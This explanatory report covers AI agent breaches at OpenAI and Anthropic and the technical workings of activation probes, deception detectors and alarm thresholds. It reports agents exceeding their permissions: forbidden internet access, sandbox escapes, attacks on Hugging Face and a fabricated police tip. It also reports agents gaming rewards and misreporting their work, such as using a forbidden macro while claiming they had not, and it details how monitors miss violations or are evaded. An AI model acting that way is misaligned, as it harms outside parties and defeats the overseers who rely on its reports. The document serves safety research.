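OpenAI had several warnings before the breach, which took place from July 11 to July 13. OpenAI gives this sequence:

| Date | Warning | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | A team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 alert were not aware of how significant this was |
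| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 5 | Monitoring raised an alert after agents' activity had made the package service unavailable | OpenAI rebuilt the service and closed the routes it knew about, and evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual activity involving the package service | Staff began stopping the evaluations the same day |

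Staff already knew which evaluation was responsible, so a better detector would not necessarily have changed the decision on June 27. Wang's distinction between detecting a violation and acting on it applies here, although people made the decision instead of a controller.

The sequence comes from OpenAI's own account. Three researchers spent a total of six days on its premises for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to July 13, and all four warnings fall outside those dates.

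OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT‑5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in the Astra class, it requires monitoring whenever they have tools. Coverage should therefore be much better, although Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor.

The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If the responders cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, uncertainty should stop a training run, rather than letting it continue as it did in June. A false alarm can therefore halt an expensive run if staff can't explain it quickly.

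OpenAI's other target is to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor flagging a problem, so an agent might have about an hour before anyone pauses it. That would have left plenty of time to intervene in July, but it is far too slow to prevent a single harmful email or payment. OpenAI is working on tools that would end an evaluation if paged staff did not respond, and eventually plans fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

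### Why Anthropic suspended live internet access

In October, Anthropic reported more cases, which it considers much less serious. According to Search Engine Journal, models worked around restrictions on public websites or submitted forms they should not have. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a homicide while working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months later.

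This is harder for a gate to handle than a connection that someone forgot to close. The model was supposed to use the web, and whether a submission does harm depends on the form's purpose and what the model writes in it. Nobody had written a rule for this, and applying one well would take a judge.

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards reliably catch such behavior. Earlier restrictions had covered only some high-risk and cybersecurity evaluations. The suspension replaces a rule that depends on interpretation with one that a firewall can enforce exactly. As a result, Anthropic had to drop some public evaluations and move others offline. Its new detection and blocking measures stopped every reported case in testing, but the tests covered only cases Anthropic already knew about.

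### How training can reward workarounds

Better boundaries would have prevented these breaches, but weak boundaries don't explain why the models looked for a way around them. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It revised that view in September, after finding that models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had been recklessly willing to cause harm to complete a task.

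Reinforcement learning may be part of the explanation. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks, software scores the results, and the behavior that led to high scores becomes more likely. Suppose a task is impossible within its stated limits, and the model attempts it 100 times. It respects the limits in 97 attempts and scores zero, but in the other three it finds a way around them, produces the required result and scores one. If the software checks only the result, training makes the workaround more likely. Over many such tasks, a model may learn to treat a restriction as just another obstacle to a high score.

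OpenAI found examples of this in the training of the model mainly responsible for its incident. One task asked an agent to set a social media post's update time to a particular value, but the interface had no way to do this. The agent went outside the interface, changed the time and received a positive reward. Attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure became more common over one training run. Impossible tasks were also a factor in the evaluation itself. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

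An experiment by Anthropic provides stronger evidence that the rewards caused the later breach than a rising rate during training, which does not prove it. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems, whereas it had misbehaved less before this training. In a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, a model trained this way carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of eight production models did so in any run. The experiment shows that rewarded cheating can have this effect, but not how much it contributed to the real incidents, because the simulated attack was deliberately easy and training on faulty environments is much worse than ordinary training. Anthropic also found no single root cause for Mythos 5's tendency to explain away evidence.

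Faulty training environments are common enough to be a practical problem. In the spring, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or opportunities to cheat. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which kept faulty environments in use.

Both laboratories are now repairing or removing such environments. OpenAI is also expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Anthropic has added a version of its escape classifier to training, modified to give the model less incentive to learn to evade it.

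Newer Claude models do better, though not consistently. In one set of simulated tasks that a model could not finish without probing or crossing a sandbox boundary, Anthropic recorded escape attempts in 59% of Mythos 5's runs and none of Mythos 5.1's. But in a simulated hacking exercise, Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. An automated auditor was trying to provoke such actions, and Mythos 5.1 took them only after stating that the environment was simulated, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower.

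## How monitors read a model's activations

Anthropic's offline monitor mostly missed Mythos 5's attack because it read the model's written claim that the target was simulated. An activation monitor reads the model's vectors instead of its text. The simplest kind uses a linear probe, which most other designs build on.

### A linear probe, step by step

To build a probe for P1, an engineer collects emails and labels each one 1 if it contains personal data and 0 if it doesn't. The engineer then runs the model, without changing it, on every email and saves the activations from one layer, often near the middle.

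The probe has one weight for every number in a token's vector. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results:

token score = w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Here x is the token's vector, w is the list of weights and d is the length of both. If vectors had only two numbers, weights of (2, −1) and activations of (3, 1) would give a score of 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5.

An email has many tokens, so the probe has to pool their scores into one. The simplest way is to take the mean, which a standard formula then turns into a probability between 0 and 1:

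pooled score = (sum of the token scores) / (number of tokens)

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(pooled score + b))

The constant b shifts all the scores up or down. Training adjusts w and b to reduce a penalty, which is −log p for an email labelled 1 and −log(1 − p) for one labelled 0, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. The engineer then chooses an alarm threshold for either p or the pooled score, since p rises with the pooled score.

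A probe uses activations the model already computes, so it adds only a few thousand multiplications per token, while a language-model judge needs billions.

### Pooling, and why long texts cause trouble

Suppose the threshold on the pooled score is +1. In a 1,000-token email, the ten tokens of a customer's address score +5 each and the other 990 score −0.5 each. The mean is (50 − 495) / 1,000 = −0.445, so the monitor raises no alarm. In a 20-token email with the same address, only ten other tokens pull the mean down, so it is +2.25 and the monitor raises an alarm.

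Taking the maximum instead of the mean solves this, since the highest score is +5 however long the email is. But it also causes more false alarms, because every harmless token is another chance to cross the threshold. If each harmless token had a 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing it, independently of the others, the maximum would wrongly flag about 1% of harmless 1,000-token texts, 63% of those with 100,000 tokens, and practically all of those with 900,000. Real token scores are not independent, but false alarms still become more likely as texts get longer. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes more misses.

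A rolling mean is a compromise in which the probe averages every run of, say, ten adjacent tokens and takes the highest average. The ten-token address still gives +5, while a single stray token at +5 among neighbors at −0.5 gives only +0.05. Ten high-scoring tokens scattered through the email would also give +0.05, so this design relies on the evidence being clustered.

An attention probe learns how much each token should count. A small neural network first transforms each token's activations into a vector y. The probe then uses two learned lists of weights, q and v:

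weight of a token = e^(q · y) / (sum of e^(q · y) over all tokens)

pooled score = sum over all tokens of weight × (v · y)

q determines how much a token counts, and v determines the score it contributes. If the probe weights each address token 100 times as heavily as any other, the 1,000-token email scores +2.26 and triggers the alarm. But a 100,000-token text with the same address scores −0.45, because enough other tokens can still dilute the address's score despite the attention weights.

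### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Dilution was a serious problem in practice. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers trained most of them on about 3,200 short examples, because training on long prompts cost 22 times as much. But users also send long prompts, and the harmless long prompts in the tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

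The researchers tried two designs that resist dilution. A MultiMax probe has several lists of scoring weights, called heads. Each head takes its single highest-scoring token, and the probe adds up these maximums. The other design computes an attention-weighted average within every run of ten tokens and takes the highest. Some of the results, with two prompted language models for comparison, were:

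| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Misses, long attacks | Weighted error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe with mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3% | 7.8% | 0.4% | 5.35% |
| Rolling-mean attention probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.38% |
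| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 13.4% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.04% |

The linear and attention probes missed nearly every long attack. MultiMax caught almost all of them but also flagged about 8% of harmless long prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82% of those prompts. The rolling-mean design has most of the benefits of both approaches, and the researchers selected it for further tests.

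The last column combines errors on nine test sets, including some that the table omits. False alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as misses, because attacks are rare and operators want to avoid blocking ordinary users. An operator with different priorities might rank the probes differently. The paper states that one of its probes outperforms all the language models, but in its main results Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro both have lower weighted error than any probe. The margins of error are wide, so the safer conclusion is that the best probes come close to these models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

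Combining a probe with a language model works better than using either alone. Kramár and colleagues' cascade sets two thresholds on the probe's score. It passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends only those in between to a language model. A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The cascade can be more accurate than the language model because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.

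Google has since drawn on these findings to add probes for cyberattack requests to the versions of Gemini that people use. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which someone keeps adjusting a request to get past the defense. In one test with requests that another model had rewritten to avoid detection, the rolling-mean probe missed 42% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

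These probes also do less than an agent's overseer needs. They classify the user's prompt, and the study did not test whether a probe can detect, partway through a response, that the model itself is doing something wrong.

### Probes for high-stakes requests

A probe can be useful without detecting violations. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognize conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as a request for medical advice. A monitoring system could then reserve its more computationally intensive checks for those conversations.

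The labels came from another language model, GPT-4o, which wrote the training examples and rated the stakes of each from 1 to 10. The researchers discarded ratings in the middle. They also removed examples that a simple word count could classify, so that the probes would not just learn to spot words like "trivial". The probes read layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers tested them on other datasets, including medical notes and mental health conversations.

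Attention probes did best on average, and probes using a simple mean did almost as well. Probes that used only the last token did consistently worse. The activations at that token can reflect the whole input, but they may not contain everything a monitor needs.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%, but the probe used roughly a millionth of the compute. Neither is good enough to block users on its own. As a first filter, the probe can run at a much higher false-alarm rate, since a false alarm then only triggers a second check. McKenzie and colleagues also found that as few as 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used significantly improved its performance.

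### What a deception probe learns from its labels

Lies are much harder to label than high-stakes requests, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model internally represents as true, whereas a request's stakes are mostly visible in the text.

Early results from linear probes looked very good. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had models argue for right and wrong answers to factual questions. Linear probes did no better than chance at telling the two apart in models with 1.5 billion parameters, but reached 70–80% accuracy in models above 7 billion and more than 90% in versions trained to reason. When they removed the direction a probe had found and trained another probe, the new one often worked too. They found about 20 such directions in one model and nearly 100 in others, so a single linear probe may capture only part of what distinguishes a deceptive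 answer.

A probe learns whatever separates the examples labelled 1 from those labelled 0, which may not be what its designer intended. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.999 for a probe on a small model, then tests such probes on answers written in eight other styles, including a pirate's and a poet's. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes that training on varied styles repairs failures caused by narrow training data.

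*The Truth Was Never Gone* also describes a subtler failure. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to find the true answer to yes-or-no questions, using only cases in which the model answers honestly. The true answer and the model's answer always match in those cases, so the probe may learn to predict the model's answer instead, and it will then be wrong every time the model lies. In the paper's tests, probes trained only on honest cases had an AUROC near zero on deceptive ones, which means they ranked almost every pair of cases with opposite true answers the wrong way round. Probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive cases reached 1.000, even on a model that had learned to answer falsely because training rewarded it, so the model still represented the truth when it gave false answers.

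Most deception probes are trained on lies that a researcher told the model to tell. The labels distinguish responses where the model was told to lie from those where it was told to be honest, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction or the role-play it prompts. Neither signal would be present when a model lies without being told to.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested this at the UK's AI Security Institute. They counted a statement as a lie only if the model believed it to be false. This definition excludes many of the models that researchers had trained to deceive for such tests. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might produce the sentence automatically. In seven existing families of such models, the three researchers found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

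The researchers therefore trained 13 models of their own. One of them treats the user as female. It uses the feminine form when asked to translate "I was very pleased" into French, but when asked directly about the user's gender, it replies that it has no information. The researchers kept only cases in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

The results below are medians of balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Random guessing would score 0.5.

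| Detector | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe from earlier work | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the lie.

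The linear probe's failure is partly one of thresholds. Its AUROC on trained lies was 0.75, so it still ranked lies above honest answers more often than not, but the threshold set on other data was badly placed. Training was also not the whole cause, since the same probe did poorly when the researchers produced the same behavior with instructions. The "did you lie?" probe did well on the instructed version, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so in its case the training does seem to be what hurt. (Earlier success rates need some care as well. Cooney and colleagues found a calibration error in the study that introduced the linear probe, and correcting it cut the share of lies caught at a 1% false-alarm rate from at least 96% to 73%.)

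### The latest deception probes

In October 2026, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at FAR.AI, a safety research organization, reported much stronger results in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on about 153,000 conversations of 28 kinds. They avoided the problem of hidden beliefs by using falsehoods that can be identified from the conversation itself, such as an assistant misreporting a tool's output. Their larger probes combine information from six layers and many tokens.

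To use a probe as a monitor, they insert a question after each of the agent's tool calls, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They supply both possible answers in turn and compare the probe's scores:

contrast = score after "No" − score after "Yes"

If the agent has done something it shouldn't, "No" is the lie, so the contrast should be high. Subtracting one score from the other cancels anything about the conversation that raises both equally.

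The researchers tested this on agents that had a hidden side task as well as the user's task. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one benchmark and 0.980 on another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The gap was wider at low false-alarm rates. With thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless steps, the best probe on the Qwen3.5 397B agent caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than Kimi K3 did. The researchers set those thresholds on the same data they tested on, so performance in new settings may be lower. They left some of the strongest commercial models out of their main comparison because their providers blocked too many requests.

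The agents in these tests were still following an instruction to pursue the side task. Other tests in the same paper came closer to studying lies told without an instruction. Models developed in China often give false answers on politically sensitive subjects because of how their developers trained them, and the probes separated those answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model.

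Hollinsworth and colleagues also used Cooney and colleagues' designs, in which earlier probes had done poorly, and added one of their own. Across these eight models, the AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.997 and was above 0.90 for five. That is a large improvement, but the two studies chose their test cases differently, so their results are not directly comparable. The improvement also may not be due to the probe, because comparing the model's own probabilities of admitting and denying the lie did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe. That simpler method might fail on a model that had learned to lie consistently, but these tests don't show whether the probe would do better.

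The model they added secretly steers paying business customers toward a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies this when asked. It behaves normally with free users. The probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 2% of the same denials to free users, which is no better than chance. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when talking to free users. If so, the probe is working correctly, but someone who tested the model only as a free user would conclude that it had no hidden goal.

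### Describing activations in words

A probe tests for one property that its designer chose in advance. Other methods train a language model to describe activations in ordinary language, which could reveal properties nobody thought to test for.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced one such method. An activation oracle is a copy of the model with further training. Its prompt contains some placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether the original model was trying to mislead someone. The software adds the activations to be explained at the placeholders.

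Activation oracles' answers are hard to trust. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that the answers were often too vague to be wrong, and that oracles pressed for detail confidently made things up. Many apparent successes came from the oracle paraphrasing the text near the activation, which anyone could have read directly. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a system with no access to the model's internals could also do well on a common test, and that descriptions often reflected the describing model's existing knowledge. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further training can leave an oracle unable to describe particular concepts, even when they may be present in the activations.

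Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested oracles on models that had learned a secret word and found that every oracle's stated confidence was useless for judging its answers. Asking the same question 20 times and measuring how often the answers agreed worked better. Having the oracle score each possible answer worked best when the researchers could list the answers in advance. Researchers are still improving activation oracles, but *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes its own capability gains as marginal.

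Anthropic has developed an alternative that needs no questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One turns an activation vector h into a written description, and the other turns the description back into a vector ĥ. Training minimizes the squared distance between the two:

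error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

A description that leaves out something important makes the original vector harder to recover. In the tests, the reconstructions accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations. This formula doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true, so the researchers start by training both copies on ordinary text summaries and penalize the first copy for drifting too far from that style.

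The method has revealed behavior that was hidden in the models' written text. During one of Mythos Preview's training tasks, the instructions forbade macros, which are small automated scripts. The model used one anyway and added a line declaring that it had not. The method's descriptions of the model's activations mentioned a presumed grader and described the line as a way to mislead that grader, although the model had written none of this. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions for more than 5% of transcripts suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned such a suspicion. This measure of suspicion rose when researchers artificially strengthened the model's internal signs of being tested and fell when they weakened them, which is good evidence that it tracks something real.

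But individual statements in the descriptions are often false, and some refer to names or quotations that don't appear in the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise relying on broad themes, especially those that recur over several tokens, and checking conclusions by other means. They could check claims about the input against the text, but there is no similar way to check claims about what the model was thinking.

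Each description can also run to several hundred tokens, so describing every token as it is produced would take far more computation than running the model. In the tests for suspicion, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript. For now, these methods look more useful for investigating a model before release or after an incident than for deciding whether an email may go out.

### What activations can add to the text

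It is natural to think of activations as containing secrets that the text lacks. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows in what sense this is wrong. Let O be everything a monitor could observe at some moment, A the model's activations, and Y whether a violation occurs. If O includes the model's entire input, and the model's calculation is fixed, then A is just the result of that calculation: A = f(O). Gao's Proposition 2 follows:

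I(Y; A | O) = 0

Once the input O is known, the activations A provide no further information about Y. Any rule h(A) that uses the activations is the same as the rule h(f(O)), which uses only the input. Someone with the full input and the model's weights could compute the activations and apply the probe. So the best possible decision from O is at least as good as the best from A.

A probe can still beat a monitor that reads the text, for three ordinary reasons. One is that the text monitor may not have the whole input. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests, for example, the language models used as monitors did not receive the agent's system prompt, which contained the hidden task. Gao's result doesn't apply here, because O leaves out something that went into A.

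The monitor may also lack access to the model's weights. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that gave the same denial of a hidden goal, one falsely and the other truthfully. The transcripts had the same form, so no reader could use them to tell the models apart, but the probe did so with an AUROC of 0.995. The models had different weights, which affected their activations.

The third reason for reading activations, and probably the most common, is that it can reduce the computation or the number of training examples a monitor needs. The model has already done a great deal of computation to work out what a conversation is about, and a probe can reuse the result. A language model that could extract as much from the text might need more computation or more training examples than an operator can provide. Similarly, the prime factors of a 300-digit number are fixed by the number,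 but being given them is very useful because they can be hard to find.

When a probe beats a text monitor, the result shows that a useful signal was easier to get from the activations than it was for that particular monitor to get from the text. As Gao points out, this does not by itself show that the probe has found a hidden intention. That may not matter to an operator who wants to catch more violations at low cost, but it matters a lot to anyone who wants to certify that a model is honest.

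### Whether a silent probe can rule out deception

Researchers disagree more about using interpretability, the study of how models work internally, for certification than about any of its other uses. Supporters argue that a capable, deceptive model could write whatever its overseers hoped to read, but would probably find it much harder to fake the computation that produces the text. They therefore see examining that computation as the realistic way to detect deception reliably, and perhaps the only one.

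The objection is that this holds internal methods to a lower standard than external ones. Models spread concepts over many neurons, and current tools recover only some of them. Nobody has a verified account of what a model is thinking to check a tool against, so it is hard to know how good the tool is. Much of a model's behavior may also come from many special cases that no simple explanation covers. A more capable model might learn to compute in ways that the tools cannot read. Above all, finding signs of deception is much easier than showing there are none, because researchers who find nothing may have looked in the wrong place.

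The evidence so far supports parts of both positions. Reading activations distinguished two identical denials, as advocates of interpretability said it could, and no one could have done this by reading the transcript. But the search found nothing in the Bird Labs case, where the probe gave no warning about the same model when the wrong kind of customer asked. Cooney and colleagues also point out that there are no confirmed examples of the highly capable, deliberately deceptive models that people most want to catch, so every test relies on substitutes that researchers built.

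The objection mainly concerns claims of very high reliability for systems far more capable than people, so probes can still be useful on today's agents. As the Gemini cascade shows, a probe that misses many cases can still improve a monitoring system if it catches some that the other monitors miss. An alarm from such a probe is a good reason to look more closely at what the agent is doing, but the absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong and does not justify removing the cap on transfers.

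## When an internal alarm can be relied on

An operator who connects a probe to an alarm has to pick one threshold and accept its errors. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that would produce more false alarms than reviewers could handle, so a monitor can have an excellent AUROC and still be useless at the threshold its operator has to use.

Suppose every email that breaks P1 scores higher than 92 of 100 harmless emails but lower than the other eight. The AUROC is 0.92. If the operator can tolerate only five false alarms per 100 harmless emails, the threshold has to fall among the scores of those eight. That is above the score of every violation, so the monitor catches no violations.

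### An AUROC of 0.922 and no detections

Gao got a very similar result on the AgentDojo benchmark with an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. After the agent read a planted instruction, and before it made its next request, a monitor read the activations at one layer and predicted whether the agent would carry out the instruction. The agent's output varies from run to run, so Gao ran each case ten times. Gao set the thresholds on separate cases, froze them, and then evaluated the monitor on the test cases only once. In 38 of the 82 test cases, the agent carried out the planted instruction at least once.

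One monitor averaged the activations over all tokens and had an AUROC of 0.922. It caught none of the 38 cases at the threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, and four at the threshold meant to give 10%.

Part of this gap arises because the AUROC is calculated over single attempts, while the false-alarm limit applied to whole cases. A case counted as a false alarm if any of its harmless attempts set off the monitor, so each case had up to ten chances to produce one, which pushed the threshold up. This way of counting suits a system that retries tasks and triggers a review whenever any attempt raises an alarm, but not one that makes a single attempt.

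Gao's main monitor, chosen in advance, read only the final token. It caught two of the 38 cases at the 5% threshold and 20 at the 10% threshold. But at the 10% threshold it raised false alarms in 14 of the 75 cases that included harmless attempts (18.7%). When Gao combined it with a text monitor, the false alarm rate was 20.0%. If the test cases had resembled those used to set the threshold, there would have been about a 0.2% chance of 14 or more false alarms. The test used different user tasks, and the threshold evidently did not carry over to them.

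An overall rate can also hide that alarms are concentrated in one type of task. At the 5% threshold, all the attacks that the main monitors caught were in the Slack tasks, and so were both of the text monitor's false alarms. The text monitor's false-alarm rate was 2.7% overall but 14.3% in Slack, so an operator who relied on the overall figure would have exposed Slack users to far more false alarms than intended.

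### What each result entitles an operator to claim

Gao sorts claims about activation monitors into three levels:

- **The information is accessible.** A probe ranks new cases well.
- **The activations add something.** The monitor also beats a capable text monitor that has the same information at the same moment.
- **The alarm is valid.** The threshold comes from independent cases, the false-alarm rate holds on new ones, the test includes enough violations, and the monitor catches enough of them to be useful. Gao required 80%.

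None of these levels shows whether acting on the alarm does any good. Before testing a claim, the evaluator has to specify what the monitor predicts, when it reads the activations, what counts as one case, and how bad a false alarm is.

Gao applied this scheme to four settings. In addition to AgentDojo, they were the high-stakes requests from McKenzie and colleagues' work, a test of whether a model was about to refuse a request, and a test of whether an agent using customer-records software in a browser was about to fail its task. At the 5% threshold, the results were:

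| Setting | AUROC, activations alone | Caught by text monitor | Caught by activations alone | Caught by both combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-stakes requests | 0.945 | 38% | 50% | 64% |
| Coming refusals | 0.934 | 61% | 72% | 72% |
| AgentDojo attacks (final token) | 0.803 | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| Browser-agent failures | 0.874 | No usable threshold | No usable threshold | No usable threshold |

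No setting reached the highest level. The high-stakes and refusal monitors reached the middle one, and the other two stayed at the lowest.

The gains in the top two rows are worth having. Adding activations to the text monitor raised the share of high-stakes requests caught by 26 percentage points, although that monitor worked only from the words used and was not hard to beat. At the 10% threshold, the gain was only eight points, which could be chance. The text monitor in the refusal test was stronger because it included forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model, but activations still added 11 points. Some of the refusal test requests had appeared in the training data, but the gain was still eight points on those that had not.

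The refusal test also shows that choosing monitors by AUROC can mean keeping the worse one. Gao retrained the monitor specifically for false-alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% threshold it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. This result was exploratory, and a similar attempt aimed at 5% made performance worse, so it is better evidence against trusting AUROC than for the training method.

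Gao acknowledges several limits. The AgentDojo and browser tests each used one small model and one layer, and AgentDojo covered only one type of attack. The 38 positive cases fell just short of the minimum of 40 that Gao had set. Gao had seen earlier results on the high-stakes and refusal data before running the analysis, and did not measure the cost of reviewing alarms or test attackers who adapt to the monitor. The four settings are not a random sample, so they don't show how often activation monitors fail. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes did much better, but their tests don't show whether a threshold would still work on new tasks, which is where Gao's monitor failed.

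### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

In the browser setting, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases from which to set a threshold, and that was too few for either 5% or 10%. The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose an operator collects m harmless cases and places the threshold at the highest score among them, so that only a higher score raises an alarm. This threshold is too low if more than 5% of all harmless cases would exceed it. For that to happen, every one of the m cases must have come from the lower-scoring 95%, and the probability of that is at most:

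0.95^m

If an alarm's true false-alarm rate is 5%, the chance that it raises no false alarms is 5.1% in 58 independent harmless cases and 4.8% in 59. An operator who wants 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5% therefore needs at least 59 harmless cases with no false alarms. The same calculation gives 29 cases for a 10% rate, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

With more harmless cases, the operator can set a lower threshold and catch more violations. At a 5% false-alarm limit, Gao could use the second-highest score for AgentDojo, which had 100 harmless cases, and the twelfth-highest for refusals, which had 372. With 23 cases, no score qualifies, so Gao's software set the threshold at infinity. The measured false-alarm rate was zero only because the monitor could never raise an alarm.

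The cases have to be independent, so ten attempts at one task count as one case. They also have to resemble the cases the monitor will meet in use, and this condition seems to have failed on AgentDojo. Having 59 harmless cases guarantees that a threshold exists, but not that any violation will score above it.

### Repeated checks and rare violations

A chatbot's monitor might check each conversation once, but an agent's monitor may check every tool call. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless run of ten checks is:

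1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

If a monitor has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm at each check, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run is 40% after ten checks and 64% after 20. Checks within one run are rarely independent, because whatever confuses the monitor at one step is often still in the conversation at the next. With ten checks, the actual chance could be anywhere from 5%, if the false alarms always occur together, to 50%, if no two ever occur in the same run.

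To keep the false-alarm rate for a whole run at 5%, each of ten independent checks would need a rate of about 0.5%. For a run with 200 tool calls, each check would need a rate of about 0.026%, and certifying a rate that low would take more than 11,000 independent harmless checks. It is much easier for the operator to set the threshold on whole runs, using the highest score from each of at least 59 harmless runs. This works even if the checks within a run are dependent, but the runs have to be about as long as those in real use, since a longer run has more chances of a high score.

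Rare violations cause a different problem. Suppose one run in 10,000 contains a violation, and a monitor catches 80% of violations with a false-alarm rate of 1% per run. Over a million runs:

| | Runs | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With a violation | 100 | 80 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,079 |

Only 80 of the 10,079 alarms (0.8%) are real, so a reviewer would go through about 125 false alarms for each real one. Catching every violation would raise the share of real alarms to only 1% (100 of 10,099). Reducing false alarms helps far more. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 7% of alarms would be real, and with a rate of 0.01%, about 44% would be.

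In a safety test where one run in ten contains a violation, about 90% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. Test sets usually contain many violations because researchers need them to measure detection, so the share of correct alarms in a test is a poor guide to the share reviewers will see in practice.

Even a rate of 0.8% may be acceptable if each alarm only sends the run to a monitor that uses more compute. The second monitor then has 99% less work and still receives 80% of the violations, which may be a very good tradeoff. Alarms that go straight to people need to be much rarer.

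### When the model changes under the probe

All of this assumes that the model stays the same, but companies often update models after release. They may fine-tune a model or quantize it, which means storing its weights with less precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. They usually keep the same probe. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested whether the probe still works after such updates.

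Duan trained probes for four properties (harmful requests, high stakes, personal data and refusal) at six layers of two open models, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. Duan then froze the probes, updated the models in up to 12 ways, and measured the probes' AUROC again, for 2,520 combinations in all.

Quantization did little damage to the probes. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases, and never dropped below 0.70, the level below which Duan counts a probe as unusable. Fine-tuning did much more damage, lowering AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and making the probe unusable in about one in seven. All the fine-tuning methods changed the model through a small set of added weights, so even a fairly light update can break a probe.

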